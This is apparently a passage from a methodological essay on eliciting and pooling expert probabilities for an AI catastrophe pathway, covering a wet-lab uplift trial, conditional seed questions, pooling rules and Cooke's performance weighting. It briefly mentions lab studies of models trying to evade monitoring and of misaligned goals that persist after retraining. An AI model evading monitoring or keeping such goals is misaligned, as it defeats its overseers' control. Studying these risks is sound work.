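Human uplift trials measure how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous, or a harmless stand-in for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The main question was how many would complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

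Four people in the language model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, which was not a significant difference. People with language models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that the models multiplied success by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

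Before anyone knew these results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
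| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know the most about this work but had the worst forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI. Across four benchmark questions, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. An analyst might therefore favor domain experts if all the seed questions were about benchmarks, but superforecasters if they were all about this trial.

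The trial meets most of the requirements for a seed. The researchers registered it in advance, the people who judged success did not know who had used a language model, and the forecasts came in before the results. But four successes out of 77 is compatible with an underlying success rate of anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the question writer has to ask what percentage of participants *in this trial* will succeed, and experts should widen their ranges to allow for luck. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial ended, though before they knew who was in which group. The question writer should state whether the original definition or the final one counts.

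A panel should also have seeds from both on-screen and laboratory uplift studies, or its scores will depend on which kind the analyst chose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies since 2023, and their findings range from no significant effect to a fourfold improvement. The fourfold figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices answered questions on a screen and did no laboratory work.

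Hong and colleagues have published the trial's results, so an analyst can no longer ask experts to forecast them. A repeat with newer models would be a good replacement. After the forecasters learned the 2025 results, their median prediction for the language model group in a 2026 repeat was 7%.

### Conditional seeds

Most of the target questions are conditional, so some of the seed questions should be too. An analyst might ask, "Suppose a named developer releases a new flagship model by 31 March 2027. What is the probability that outside researchers publish a way around its safeguards within 30 days?" The analyst discards the question if the developer releases no such model by that date, and otherwise scores the answer like any other.

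Discarding questions whose conditions are not met does not in itself make the scores unfair, because an expert who gives accurate conditional probabilities should still be calibrated on the rest. But it leaves fewer questions to score. If each condition has a 40% chance of being met, 30 conditional seed questions will leave about 12.

The seeds that remain also tend to come from one kind of world. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of 30 conditions comes true with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Once a condition is true, its event has probability 0.7 in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one. Learning that a condition came true raises the probability of fast progress to 0.8, so the right answer to every question is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62. In the fast world the analyst keeps about 24 seeds, and about 17 of those events happen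 (70%). In the slow world the analyst keeps about six, and about two happen (30%). The forecasts of an expert who correctly said 0.62 every time will look too low in the fast world and far too high in the slow one. Since only one of these worlds will occur, an expert's score depends partly on guessing which one. The remedy is to choose conditions that have little to do with each other.

Conditions that come true are also mostly ones that were likely to begin with. M has a probability of only 0.25 in the running example and describes a world unlike the present, so good conditional judgment about a routine product release is weak evidence of good judgment about M. Experts may also put less effort into conditions they consider far-fetched, since they don't expect anyone to score those answers. The analyst has to wait until every condition's and event's deadline has passed, because scoring early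 would keep only the conditions that came true quickly.

Past data can supply conditional seed questions that never have to be discarded. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 53 people in the language model group succeeded at growing cells, and four of them also completed the other two core tasks. An analyst could have asked, "Of the people who succeed at growing cells, what percentage will complete all three tasks?" The answer is 7.5% for the language model group and 12% (five of 42) for the internet group. The question has the same structure as a step in a pathway model, and at least one participant was almost certain to meet its condition.

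A conditional answer can also be compared with the same expert's later opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, and the median probability of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a repeat produces roughly those numbers, the institute can ask the same people again. A forecaster who said 0.7% but stays at 0.3% either learned something else in the meantime or misjudged how the result would affect them. This tests only whether the forecaster is consistent, but it works even for events that nobody expects to see.

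### Steps without a close seed

C has plenty of close seeds because people already measure capabilities and sales every few months. For M and F, the closest seeds come from laboratory experiments. Researchers can count how often a model tries to evade monitoring in a test, or train a bad goal into a small model and see whether retraining removes it. Those seeds draw on the right expertise, but in the chain, F concerns a widely deployed system whose goals went wrong unintentionally and whose developers may be under commercial pressure to keep it running.

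H has no close seed question, since M and F have never happened together. The nearest questions are about other emergencies, such as how many days a region will take to restore power after the next major storm. The answers could show that an emergency planner gives sensible ranges. But a storm does not react to the repair crews, so a planner with an excellent record on storms may have no better idea than anyone else of how H would go.

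## Combining the experts' answers

After the last round, the analyst usually has several different probabilities for each step and needs one. The three experts' estimates of P(F|C,M) were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, which average 0.30, but other common rules give anything from 0.04 to 0.26. The appropriate rule depends on why the experts differ. They may be judging the same evidence with some personal error, each may have evidence the others lack, or they may hold rival views of how AI systems work, in which case at most one of those views is right.

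### Rules for a single probability

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to one. Under equal weighting, each weight is 1/n. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which common rules give exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when one of several alternative cases applies, each report is correct for its own case, and the weights are the probabilities of the cases. Three experts with three theories of how models acquire goals would fit this description if the analyst thought each theory equally likely to be true.

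The median is the middle answer, here 0.20. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so it protects the result from slips like the starfish count of 60 in the reef study. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that this helps only if the outlying answers are wrong. If the expert who said 0.60 knows something the others don't, the median discards that knowledge. The case for the median is stronger for open-ended quantities such as the number of deaths. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts sometimes make enormous errors on such questions, and uses simulated data to show that averages of numbers like these may never stabilize, however many experts there are.

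The geometric mean of odds works on odds, o = p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O/(1 + O)

For F, the three odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. Their product is 0.0417, the cube root of that is 0.347, and the pooled probability is 0.26. It matters for catastrophe models that the pooled answer is zero if even one expert with nonzero weight answers zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same effect in a closely related rule as a veto, which no expert has under a linear pool.

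Averages of either kind tend to be too close to one half when experts have different evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random from the basket is flipped and lands heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. Two forecasters who have each seen one flip land heads will therefore both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips of that coin, it is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

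Forecasters often deal with this by "extremizing", which means pushing the pooled answer away from one half. With odds, the analyst raises O to a power γ greater than one. Setting γ to the number of experts multiplies all their odds together, which is correct for the two separate flips (2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 4/5).

| Rule | Pooled P(F\|C,M) |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.26 |
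| Median | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of odds, γ = 1.5 | 0.17 |
| All three odds multiplied, γ = 3 | 0.04 |

Extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but it seems a bad idea for AI catastrophe. The analyst needs past questions with known outcomes to choose how far to move the average. Hanea's group used a different formula and tuned it on 25 social science findings whose replication results were known. The same setting would turn an average of 0.30 for F into 0.06. AI experts also read many of the same papers, so they are more like the forecasters who saw one flip than those who saw two.

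The other difficulty is that one half may be the wrong place to push away from. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying odds is correct only if the experts started from a probability of 50%. If they shared some other starting probability π, the combined odds of two experts are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

Suppose two experts both started at 0.1% for some disaster, and each found independent evidence that raised the probability to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 10, so together they multiply the odds by about 100, and the combined probability is about 9%. Multiplying the experts' final odds together without dividing by their shared starting odds gives 0.01%. The correction therefore requires a shared starting probability, and for most steps of an AI pathway nobody can say what that is.

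### Cooke's weights

The Classical Model uses the linear pool but takes the weights from the seed questions. Before the analyst rescales them to add up to one, the weights are

weight = calibration score × informativeness, if the calibration score is at least α

weight = 0, if it is below α

The analyst finds the cutoff α by trying each expert's calibration score in turn. The highest score leaves only the best-calibrated expert on the panel, the next highest leaves the best two, and so on. For each panel, the analyst pools the experts' distributions for the seed questions and scores the result as if it came from another expert. The analyst then keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and informativeness.

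The cutoff also makes the weights proper in the long run, so experts get the most weight by answering honestly (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Some analysts skip the search and give every expert a weight proportional to the product of the two scores. These non-optimized weights spread influence more widely but lack that guarantee.

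Global weights use each expert's average informativeness over all the seeds, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Item-specific weights use the informativeness of the expert's answer to each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on that question only. Colson and Cooke report that practitioners use the item-specific version most often. That version works less well for yes-or-no steps, because the usual measure of informativeness for a single probability is its distance from 50%. An expert who says 0.50 for M would have no weight on M, however good their record.

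In *ANDURIL*, a guide to open-source software for the Classical Model, Leontaris and Morales-Nápoles analyze a real panel of nine experts who answered 13 seed questions for a study of the Mexican economy. Seven had calibration scores of 0.0015 or less. The other two scored 0.28 and 0.053, so with a cutoff of 0.05 they received all the weight, split 84% and 16%.

Lowering the cutoff added a third expert with less than half a percent of the weight. This raised the pooled calibration score from 0.27 to 0.61, presumably because one or two true values ended up on the other side of a percentile. Leontaris and Morales-Nápoles also chose weights themselves, giving 60% to the best-calibrated expert and 40% to one who had scored only 0.0015, and this combination scored 0.69. It could not be found by searching for a cutoff, since that search is limited to weights that follow the individual scores.

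Optimized weights usually fall on very few people. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the item-specific pool consisted of only the best expert. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight and found that optimized weights were about as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.5 experts had shared the weight equally. Without the optimized cutoff, they were about as concentrated as if three to five experts had.

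Which expert gets the most weight can also depend on a few seeds. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recalculated the weights for the 2018 ice-sheet panel from every set of 13 of its 16 seeds. Eight of the 20 experts received weight on at least one set, and seven of those eight received zero weight on some sets and 100% on others.

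### Averaging ranges

For quantities, such as how long a developer takes to respond to M, the experts give ranges, which can be averaged in two ways. One way is to average the percentiles, which means averaging the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Cooke and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each of the originals, and both experts consider it very unlikely to contain the true value.

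In a linear pool, the analyst takes each possible value and averages the two experts' probabilities that the quantity lies below it. The resulting distribution has a 90% range from about 0 to about 11 and preserves the experts' disagreement, with most of the probability at the two ends.

Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, describe the two methods as horizontal and vertical averaging, after the directions in which they combine the experts' cumulative curves on a graph. A short derivation, which Colson and Cooke reproduce, explains why the horizontal method gives such narrow results. As we move up through one expert's percentiles, the value changes quickly where the density is low and slowly where it is high, at a rate of one divided by the density. Averaging percentiles averages these rates. If f and g are the two experts' densities at the same percentile,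 the density h of the result there satisfies

1/h = ½ (1/f + 1/g)

so h is the harmonic mean of f and g. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.50, but their harmonic mean is about 0.02. Percentile averaging therefore puts little probability in the long tails and gaps that would record a disagreement.

Anyone who combines IDEA answers by separately averaging the lowest values, the best estimates and the highest values is averaging percentiles, which is easy to do by accident. In a real case from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while averaging their distributions gave a median quite close to 200.

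Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested both methods on 49 studies. Percentile averages failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 28 of them, compared with two for equally weighted distributions and three for performance-weighted ones. However, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, found that percentile averaging did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. They also showed that both methods give the same mean and that percentile averaging always gives the lower variance.

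The two results may be compatible. Professional economic forecasters look at much the same data. If they differ mostly through small personal errors, a linear pool, which averages their distributions, adds those errors to the uncertainty about the economy and comes out too wide. Disagreements among experts on AI catastrophe are often more like one expert giving a range of 0 to 1 and another giving 10 to 11, so averaging their distributions is much safer.

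### Multiplying before or after averaging

For a pathway, the analyst can average the experts' answers at each step and multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's own answers and then average the products. These two methods can give very different results, a complication that doesn't arise with a single question.

| | P(A) | P(B\|A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
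| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaged step by step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Averaged as whole chains | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 0.82 in the last row is 0.41 divided by 0.50. Neither expert gave that figure and the analyst never calculated an average that produced it, but the whole-chain answer implies it. Written out for experts with equal weights, the implied conditional probability is

P(B|A) = [P₁(A) × P₁(B|A) + P₂(A) × P₂(B|A)] / [P₁(A) + P₂(A)]

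This is an average of the two experts' conditional probabilities, with each expert weighted in proportion to the probability they gave to A. Expert 1 starts with half the weight and has 90% of it once we suppose A. The arithmetic is the same as in the shared-cause example, where M raised the probability that alignment is hard. Here the rival hypotheses are "expert 1 is right" and "expert 2 is right", and A is much more likely under the first.

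The gap between 0.41 and 0.25 is the covariance of the experts' answers across the two steps. The whole-chain average is higher than the step-by-step result when experts who give high answers to one step also give high answers to the next. If expert 1 had instead said 0.9 and 0.1, and expert 2 had said 0.1 and 0.9, both whole-chain answers would be 0.09, while the step-by-step method would still give 0.25. Positive covariance seems more likely for AI risk, because an expert's general optimism or pessimism probably affects their answer to every step.

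Switching to another pooling rule doesn't remove the problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the trade-off between linear pools and logarithmic pools, the family that includes the geometric mean of odds. With a linear pool, the analyst can add up the probabilities of separate outcomes before or after pooling and get the same result, but the result depends on whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. With a logarithmic pool, the order matters for adding but not for updating. Only a formula that gives one expert all the weight makes the order irrelevant for both.

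For the two experts in the table, taking the geometric mean of odds at each step and multiplying the results gives P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Taking the geometric mean of their odds on "A and B" directly gives 0.17. A logarithmic pool of the three end states (A and B, A without B, no A) gives 0.19. This pool implies a P(B|A) of 0.50, the same as pooling the experts' conditional probabilities directly. But it lowers P(A) from 0.5 to 0.375, only because the analyst split A into two outcomes.

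*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* also notes that some statisticians don't consider these inconsistencies a fault, since a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that when experts start from different priors, we should not want pooling and updating to give the same result in either order. That seems right when experts hold rival theories, because if A happens, the expert who expected it deserves more trust than before, and a method with fixed weights ignores this.

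### Carrying one expert's answers through the chain

Whether the whole-chain average is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the true probabilities of both steps are 0.5, and that expert 1 overstates each by 0.4 and expert 2 understates each by 0.4. The step-by-step average cancels these biases and gives the true joint probability, 0.25, while the whole-chain average gives 0.41, which is much too high. If instead one of the two experts has the right theory, and we have no idea which, the correct probability is 0.41.

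Step-by-step averaging is also the only option when different specialists answer different steps, because no one has given an answer for the whole chain. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes a method of this kind for causal networks. The method combines the experts' diagrams, then pools the conditional probabilities for each node.

For AI catastrophe, the case for keeping each expert's answers together is fairly strong. The conditional questions asked each expert to suppose that the earlier steps had happened and revise their view of the world accordingly, and one expert's answers form a consistent account. Combining one expert's P(M|C) with another's P(F|C,M) can produce a chain that neither would accept. Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together in SaferAI's models. Many times over, their simulation picks an expert at random, with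 equal probability, and takes every factor from that expert.

The analyst should still ask about the individual steps, because the answers can show which experts to trust. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he doesn't know for the probability that Nixon lives in each state and is an extraterrestrial, and the probability that he lives in each state and is not. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial options seriously, the man has good reason to ignore that professor's views on New Jersey. He would not have learned this if he had asked only about the two states.

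Whole-chain averaging has two practical problems. Every expert must answer every step, including those outside their field, and the experts who thought the early steps likely have the most influence over the late ones. A machine learning researcher with a high estimate for M could determine the figure for H. One remedy is to let all the experts revise their answers after hearing from the specialists on each step.

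Another option is to add the cause of the disagreement to the model, as with "alignment is hard" in the shared-cause example. Within each case, the analyst averages the specialists' answers for each step and multiplies the averages. The analyst then weights the two products by the probabilities of the cases and adds them. This uses each specialist's answers only for the steps they know about, while still allowing the steps to be correlated.

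### Three experts on the C-M-F-H chain

Call the three experts on F Ines, Jonas and Petra, and suppose that they answer all four steps as follows.

| | P(C) | P(M\|C) | P(F\|C,M) | P(H\|C,M,F) | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| Jonas | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.48% |
| Petra | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| Step averages | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.2% |

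The step averages are the same as the illustrative figures at the start, so multiplying them again gives 1.2%. The average of the three whole-chain answers is 3.8%, about three times as high. Nearly all of the 3.8% comes from Petra. She thought the earlier steps were much more likely than the others did, so she has 88% of the effective weight at H. The implied P(H|C,M,F) is therefore 0.37, close to her 0.40.

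The median of the whole-chain answers is 0.48%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.47%. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 would reduce that to 0.03%. All of these rules use the same panel and give every expert equal weight.

Now suppose the experts have also answered ten seed questions. Jonas is well calibrated, with a calibration score of 0.83. Petra scores 0.10 and Ines 0.002. Their informativeness scores are 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6, respectively. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.747, 0.12 and 0.0032, so Jonas gets 86% of the weight, Petra 14% and Ines 0.4%.

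| Weights | Averaged step by step | Averaged as whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Jonas 86%, Petra 14%, Ines 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Ines 86%, Petra 14%, Jonas 0.4% | 0.14% | 1.5% |
| All on Jonas | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| All on Ines | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| All on Petra | 10.8% | 10.8% |

With 86% of the weight on Jonas, the whole-chain figure is still four times his own answer. Petra's answer has only 14% of the weight but accounts for more than three quarters of the figure. A linear pool of small probabilities is sensitive to its highest member, so moderate changes in the other experts' weights matter less than one might expect. Swapping Ines's and Jonas's seed scores (third row) lowers the whole-chain figure only from 1.9% to 1.5%, but it lowers the step-by-step figure by a factor of more than six.

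The cutoff makes a bigger difference. If the search sets α above 0.10, Petra drops out and the answer falls from 1.9% to 0.48%. With all the weight on one expert, the order of averaging and multiplying no longer matters, but the answer could range from 0.02% to 10.8%, a factor of about 600, depending on who that expert is. In the ice-sheet panel, replacing a few seeds could be enough to change which expert got the most weight.

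Even without a cutoff, the weights depend on treating the ten seeds as independent. If they contain only as much information as five independent seeds, a rough correction is to halve the test statistic. This raises the three calibration scores to 0.93, 0.37 and 0.06. Petra's weight rises to 33%, and the whole-chain figure doubles to 3.8%, the same as with equal weights. Calleo made the same correction to the optimized weights in 45 published studies. More than 5% of the weight moved in 44% of the studies, and a different expert received the most weight in 9%.

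The example also assumes that experts who are good at giving ranges for quantities are also good at giving probabilities for events. Hanea and colleagues caution that the evidence for performance weighting comes from quantities. An analyst who still wants to use the weights on a pathway should choose the pooling rule, the order of multiplication and how to treat the cutoff before seeing any answers to the target questions. These three experts are so far apart that an analyst who chose afterwards could get almost any result between 0.02% and 10.8%.

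## Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Seed questions take time to write and answer, so performance weighting is worth the trouble only if it gives better results than equal weighting. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that performance weighting scored higher in 76 of 78 Classical Model studies, where the score is calibration multiplied by informativeness. But these results are in-sample. The analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to choose them, so performance weighting should be expected to score higher.

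The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become available. Researchers therefore rely on cross-validation, using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them.

### Tests on held-out questions

Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008, as Colson and Cooke recount. He removed one seed question from a study, recalculated the weights from the others, used the weighted pool to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do better in nine or more of the studies about 21% of the time.

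Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to more studies, with mixed results. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies. Their 2009 paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, found that performance weighting's score fell considerably on left-out questions and no longer clearly beat equal weighting. They doubted that the gain justified the effort of writing seed questions. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from those in the original database, so Lin and Cheng's calculations may contain errors.

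Cooke's more basic objection is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If an analyst weights the experts by the probability each gave to those results, they get equal weight, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favor the first expert by four to one. The pool's probability of heads rises to (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68, so it gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result raises the weight of whoever predicted it badly. Over all ten tosses, the probability the pool gives to the results is almost 90 times lower than it would be for ten new tosses with the same mix of heads and tails.

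Later tests held back more questions at once. Cooke split the seeds in half in each of 13 studies with at least 16 seeds, and used each half to predict the other. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible division of the seeds in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and ran it on 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights in their main comparison. Cooke and colleagues then extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33.

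| Test | Seeds held back | Result for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | Better in 9 of 14 studies |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | One at a time | Significantly better across 28 studies |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | One at a time | No significant difference across 40 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | Better in 45 of 62 studies |
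| Colson and Cooke | 20% | Better in 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | Better in 42 of 49 studies |

Chance alone would produce 42 or more wins out of 49 about twice in ten million tries. If the results for the first 33 studies did not change, performance weighting won all 16 new ones. The 62 studies in Eggstaff's test are not fully independent, because he divided the longest ones into parts that shared the same experts. Without those parts and the studies that also appear among the newer 33, performance weighting won 31 of 40.

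The results depend somewhat on how researchers divide the seed questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, advised setting the weights on fewer than half of the seeds and keeping at least eight for the test. Four years later, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds, because weights based on one or two questions are erratic and don't resemble the weights a real study would use. When they used only 20% of the seeds, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 19 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. The later choice seems right, but in a study with ten seeds it leaves only two for the test.

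### What the wins consist of

Performance weighting does better on these tests because its ranges are narrower. In the 49 studies, the equally weighted pools were better calibrated on held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for the performance-weighted pools. The performance-weighted pools made up for this by being more informative. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

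Cooke and colleagues compare these calibration scores with 0.5, the average for a perfectly calibrated expert on a long test. But a two-question test has only a few possible scores.

| Where the two true values fall | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| Both inside the 90% range, on opposite sides of the median | 0.94 |
| Both inside the 90% range, on the same side | 0.36 |
| One inside and one outside | 0.19 |
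| Both outside | Below 0.03 |

For a perfectly calibrated pool, the first two results each have a probability of 0.405, the third 0.18 and the fourth 0.01, so the average score is about 0.56. For a pool whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 74% of the time, the average is 0.43, the same as for the performance-weighted pools. This conversion is rough because some of the studies had more than ten seeds, and medians that are consistently too high or too low would also reduce the score. The bias in Cooke's coin example remains when an analyst holds back two tosses instead of one, so 0.43 may somewhat understate how well performance-weighted pools do on new questions.

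Short tests are also lenient about poor calibration. Equally weighted pools involve no fitting, so their calibration should not depend on which seeds the analyst holds back. But Nane and Cooke report that these pools have an average calibration score of 0.31 on the full sets of seeds in the 49 studies, far below their 0.54 on the small test sets. A short test affects both methods, but it reduces the penalty for poor calibration without reducing the reward for narrow ranges, so it can distort the comparison, contrary to Colson and Cooke's argument that it affects both equally. On two questions, a pool with 74% coverage needs to be only about 30% more informative than a perfectly calibrated pool to get the higher score. On 20 questions it would need a much larger advantage.

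Measuring the loss of calibration precisely would take a lot of data. Cooke calculated that it would take about 90 studies with ten seeds each, more than any of these tests had, to distinguish a perfectly calibrated pool from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

A decision-maker may still want the narrower ranges. Equal weighting can produce ranges too wide to help choose between two policies, and a fishery manager might accept more outcomes outside the range to get a usable estimate. That trade looks worse for catastrophes. Suppose a government sizes its emergency reserves to the 95th percentile of some harm, the upper end of the range. If the range contains the true value 74% of the time and the misses fall equally above and below it, the harm will exceed the reserves about one time in eight, rather than the one in 20 the government expected.

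### Point forecasts

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the weights make single-number forecasts more accurate. Errors from a plain average of the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equally weighted pool. They call these improvements of 65% and 46%, but the pooled medians' errors were actually 39% and 32% smaller.

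Most of that gain comes from averaging whole distributions instead of medians, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, from 1.65 to 1.46. Even that is probably too high, because Cooke and colleagues appear to have set the weights on the same questions they used to measure the error. The performance-weighted median was within 10% of the true value on 94 of 569 questions, and the equally weighted median on 81.

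Eggstaff's test offers better evidence because it used held-out questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons. But these comparisons reuse the same answers repeatedly, and a few studies with many seeds account for most of them, since ten seeds can be split into training and test sets in 1,022 ways and 17 seeds in 131,070.

The Classical Model does not directly score experts on how close their estimates are to the truth. Nane and Cooke found that well-calibrated experts tended to have smaller percentage errors, but the rank correlation had a magnitude of only 0.25. An analyst who uses the model and needs only a best estimate may therefore be choosing experts for the wrong skill.

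### Whether some experts are really better

Performance weighting would be pointless if experts' scores differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested for this by reshuffling answers within each panel. For a panel of 15 experts, they took the 15 answers to each seed question and dealt them out at random to 15 imaginary experts, shuffling separately for each question so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They then scored the imaginary panel and repeated the process 1,000 times for each study.

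If tiredness, mood and distraction explain the differences between experts, a real panel should look much like the reshuffled ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than most of its reshuffled versions. In 20 studies, it scored higher than at least 95% of them, whereas chance would produce only two or three such studies. Real panels can have higher averages because some members are consistently good across questions. Reshuffling mixes their answers with those of poor judges, and the calibration score falls so steeply that nearly everyone in the reshuffled panel does badly. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could be the whole explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

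The real panels' lowest scores were even harder to explain by luck than their highest ones. Seed questions may therefore identify the worst experts better than the best one, which supports removing a few experts rather than giving one expert all the weight.

Cooke and colleagues go further and say the result refutes the view that equal weighting is at least as good, but that doesn't follow. Even if experts differ in lasting ways, a ten-question test can measure those differences badly, and an equal average also cancels errors that a pool of one or two experts would keep. The lasting difference may also be just that some experts habitually give narrow ranges. If so, the analyst could widen those ranges and still use what the experts know.

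Reweighting experts also can't help much when nearly all of them miss in the same direction. On one question in the ice-sheet study, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts. Across that study, differences between questions explained far more of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions than differences between experts did. Nane and Cooke found the same general pattern across the 23 studies with at least ten experts and ten seeds.

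The small share for experts does not mean they were equally good. In the scoring example, Ruth is well calibrated and Sam is wildly overconfident, but both had as many true values above their medians as below, so the true values would fall at nearly the same average percentile for both. The two findings are compatible because experts can differ persistently in how well their ranges reflect what they know while sharing many of their errors about which way the answer will go. A pathway model is more exposed to the shared errors. If the whole panel underestimates how hard alignment is, performance weighting will only shift weight among people who are all too optimistic.

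### Where weighting added little

Hemming and colleagues applied several versions of performance weighting to the eight expert groups in the Great Barrier Reef study, which followed the IDEA protocol. The median calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with any of the performance weights. The optimized weights narrowed the experts' ranges, raising informativeness from 1.14 to about 1.6, but in some groups they produced best estimates less accurate than the median individual's. All of these results are in-sample, which is the most favorable test for performance weighting. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will.

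The results of Colson and Cooke's cross-validation also varied widely between studies. The performance-weighted pool's combined score was 7.5 times the equally weighted pool's in one study and only 0.44 times in another. The quality of the best experts predicted which method would score higher, but the number of experts and the number of seeds did not. The typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equally weighted score was 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 otherwise. In the larger set of 49 studies, the ratio was 2.1 when the best expert scored above 0.5 and 1.2 when no expert did.

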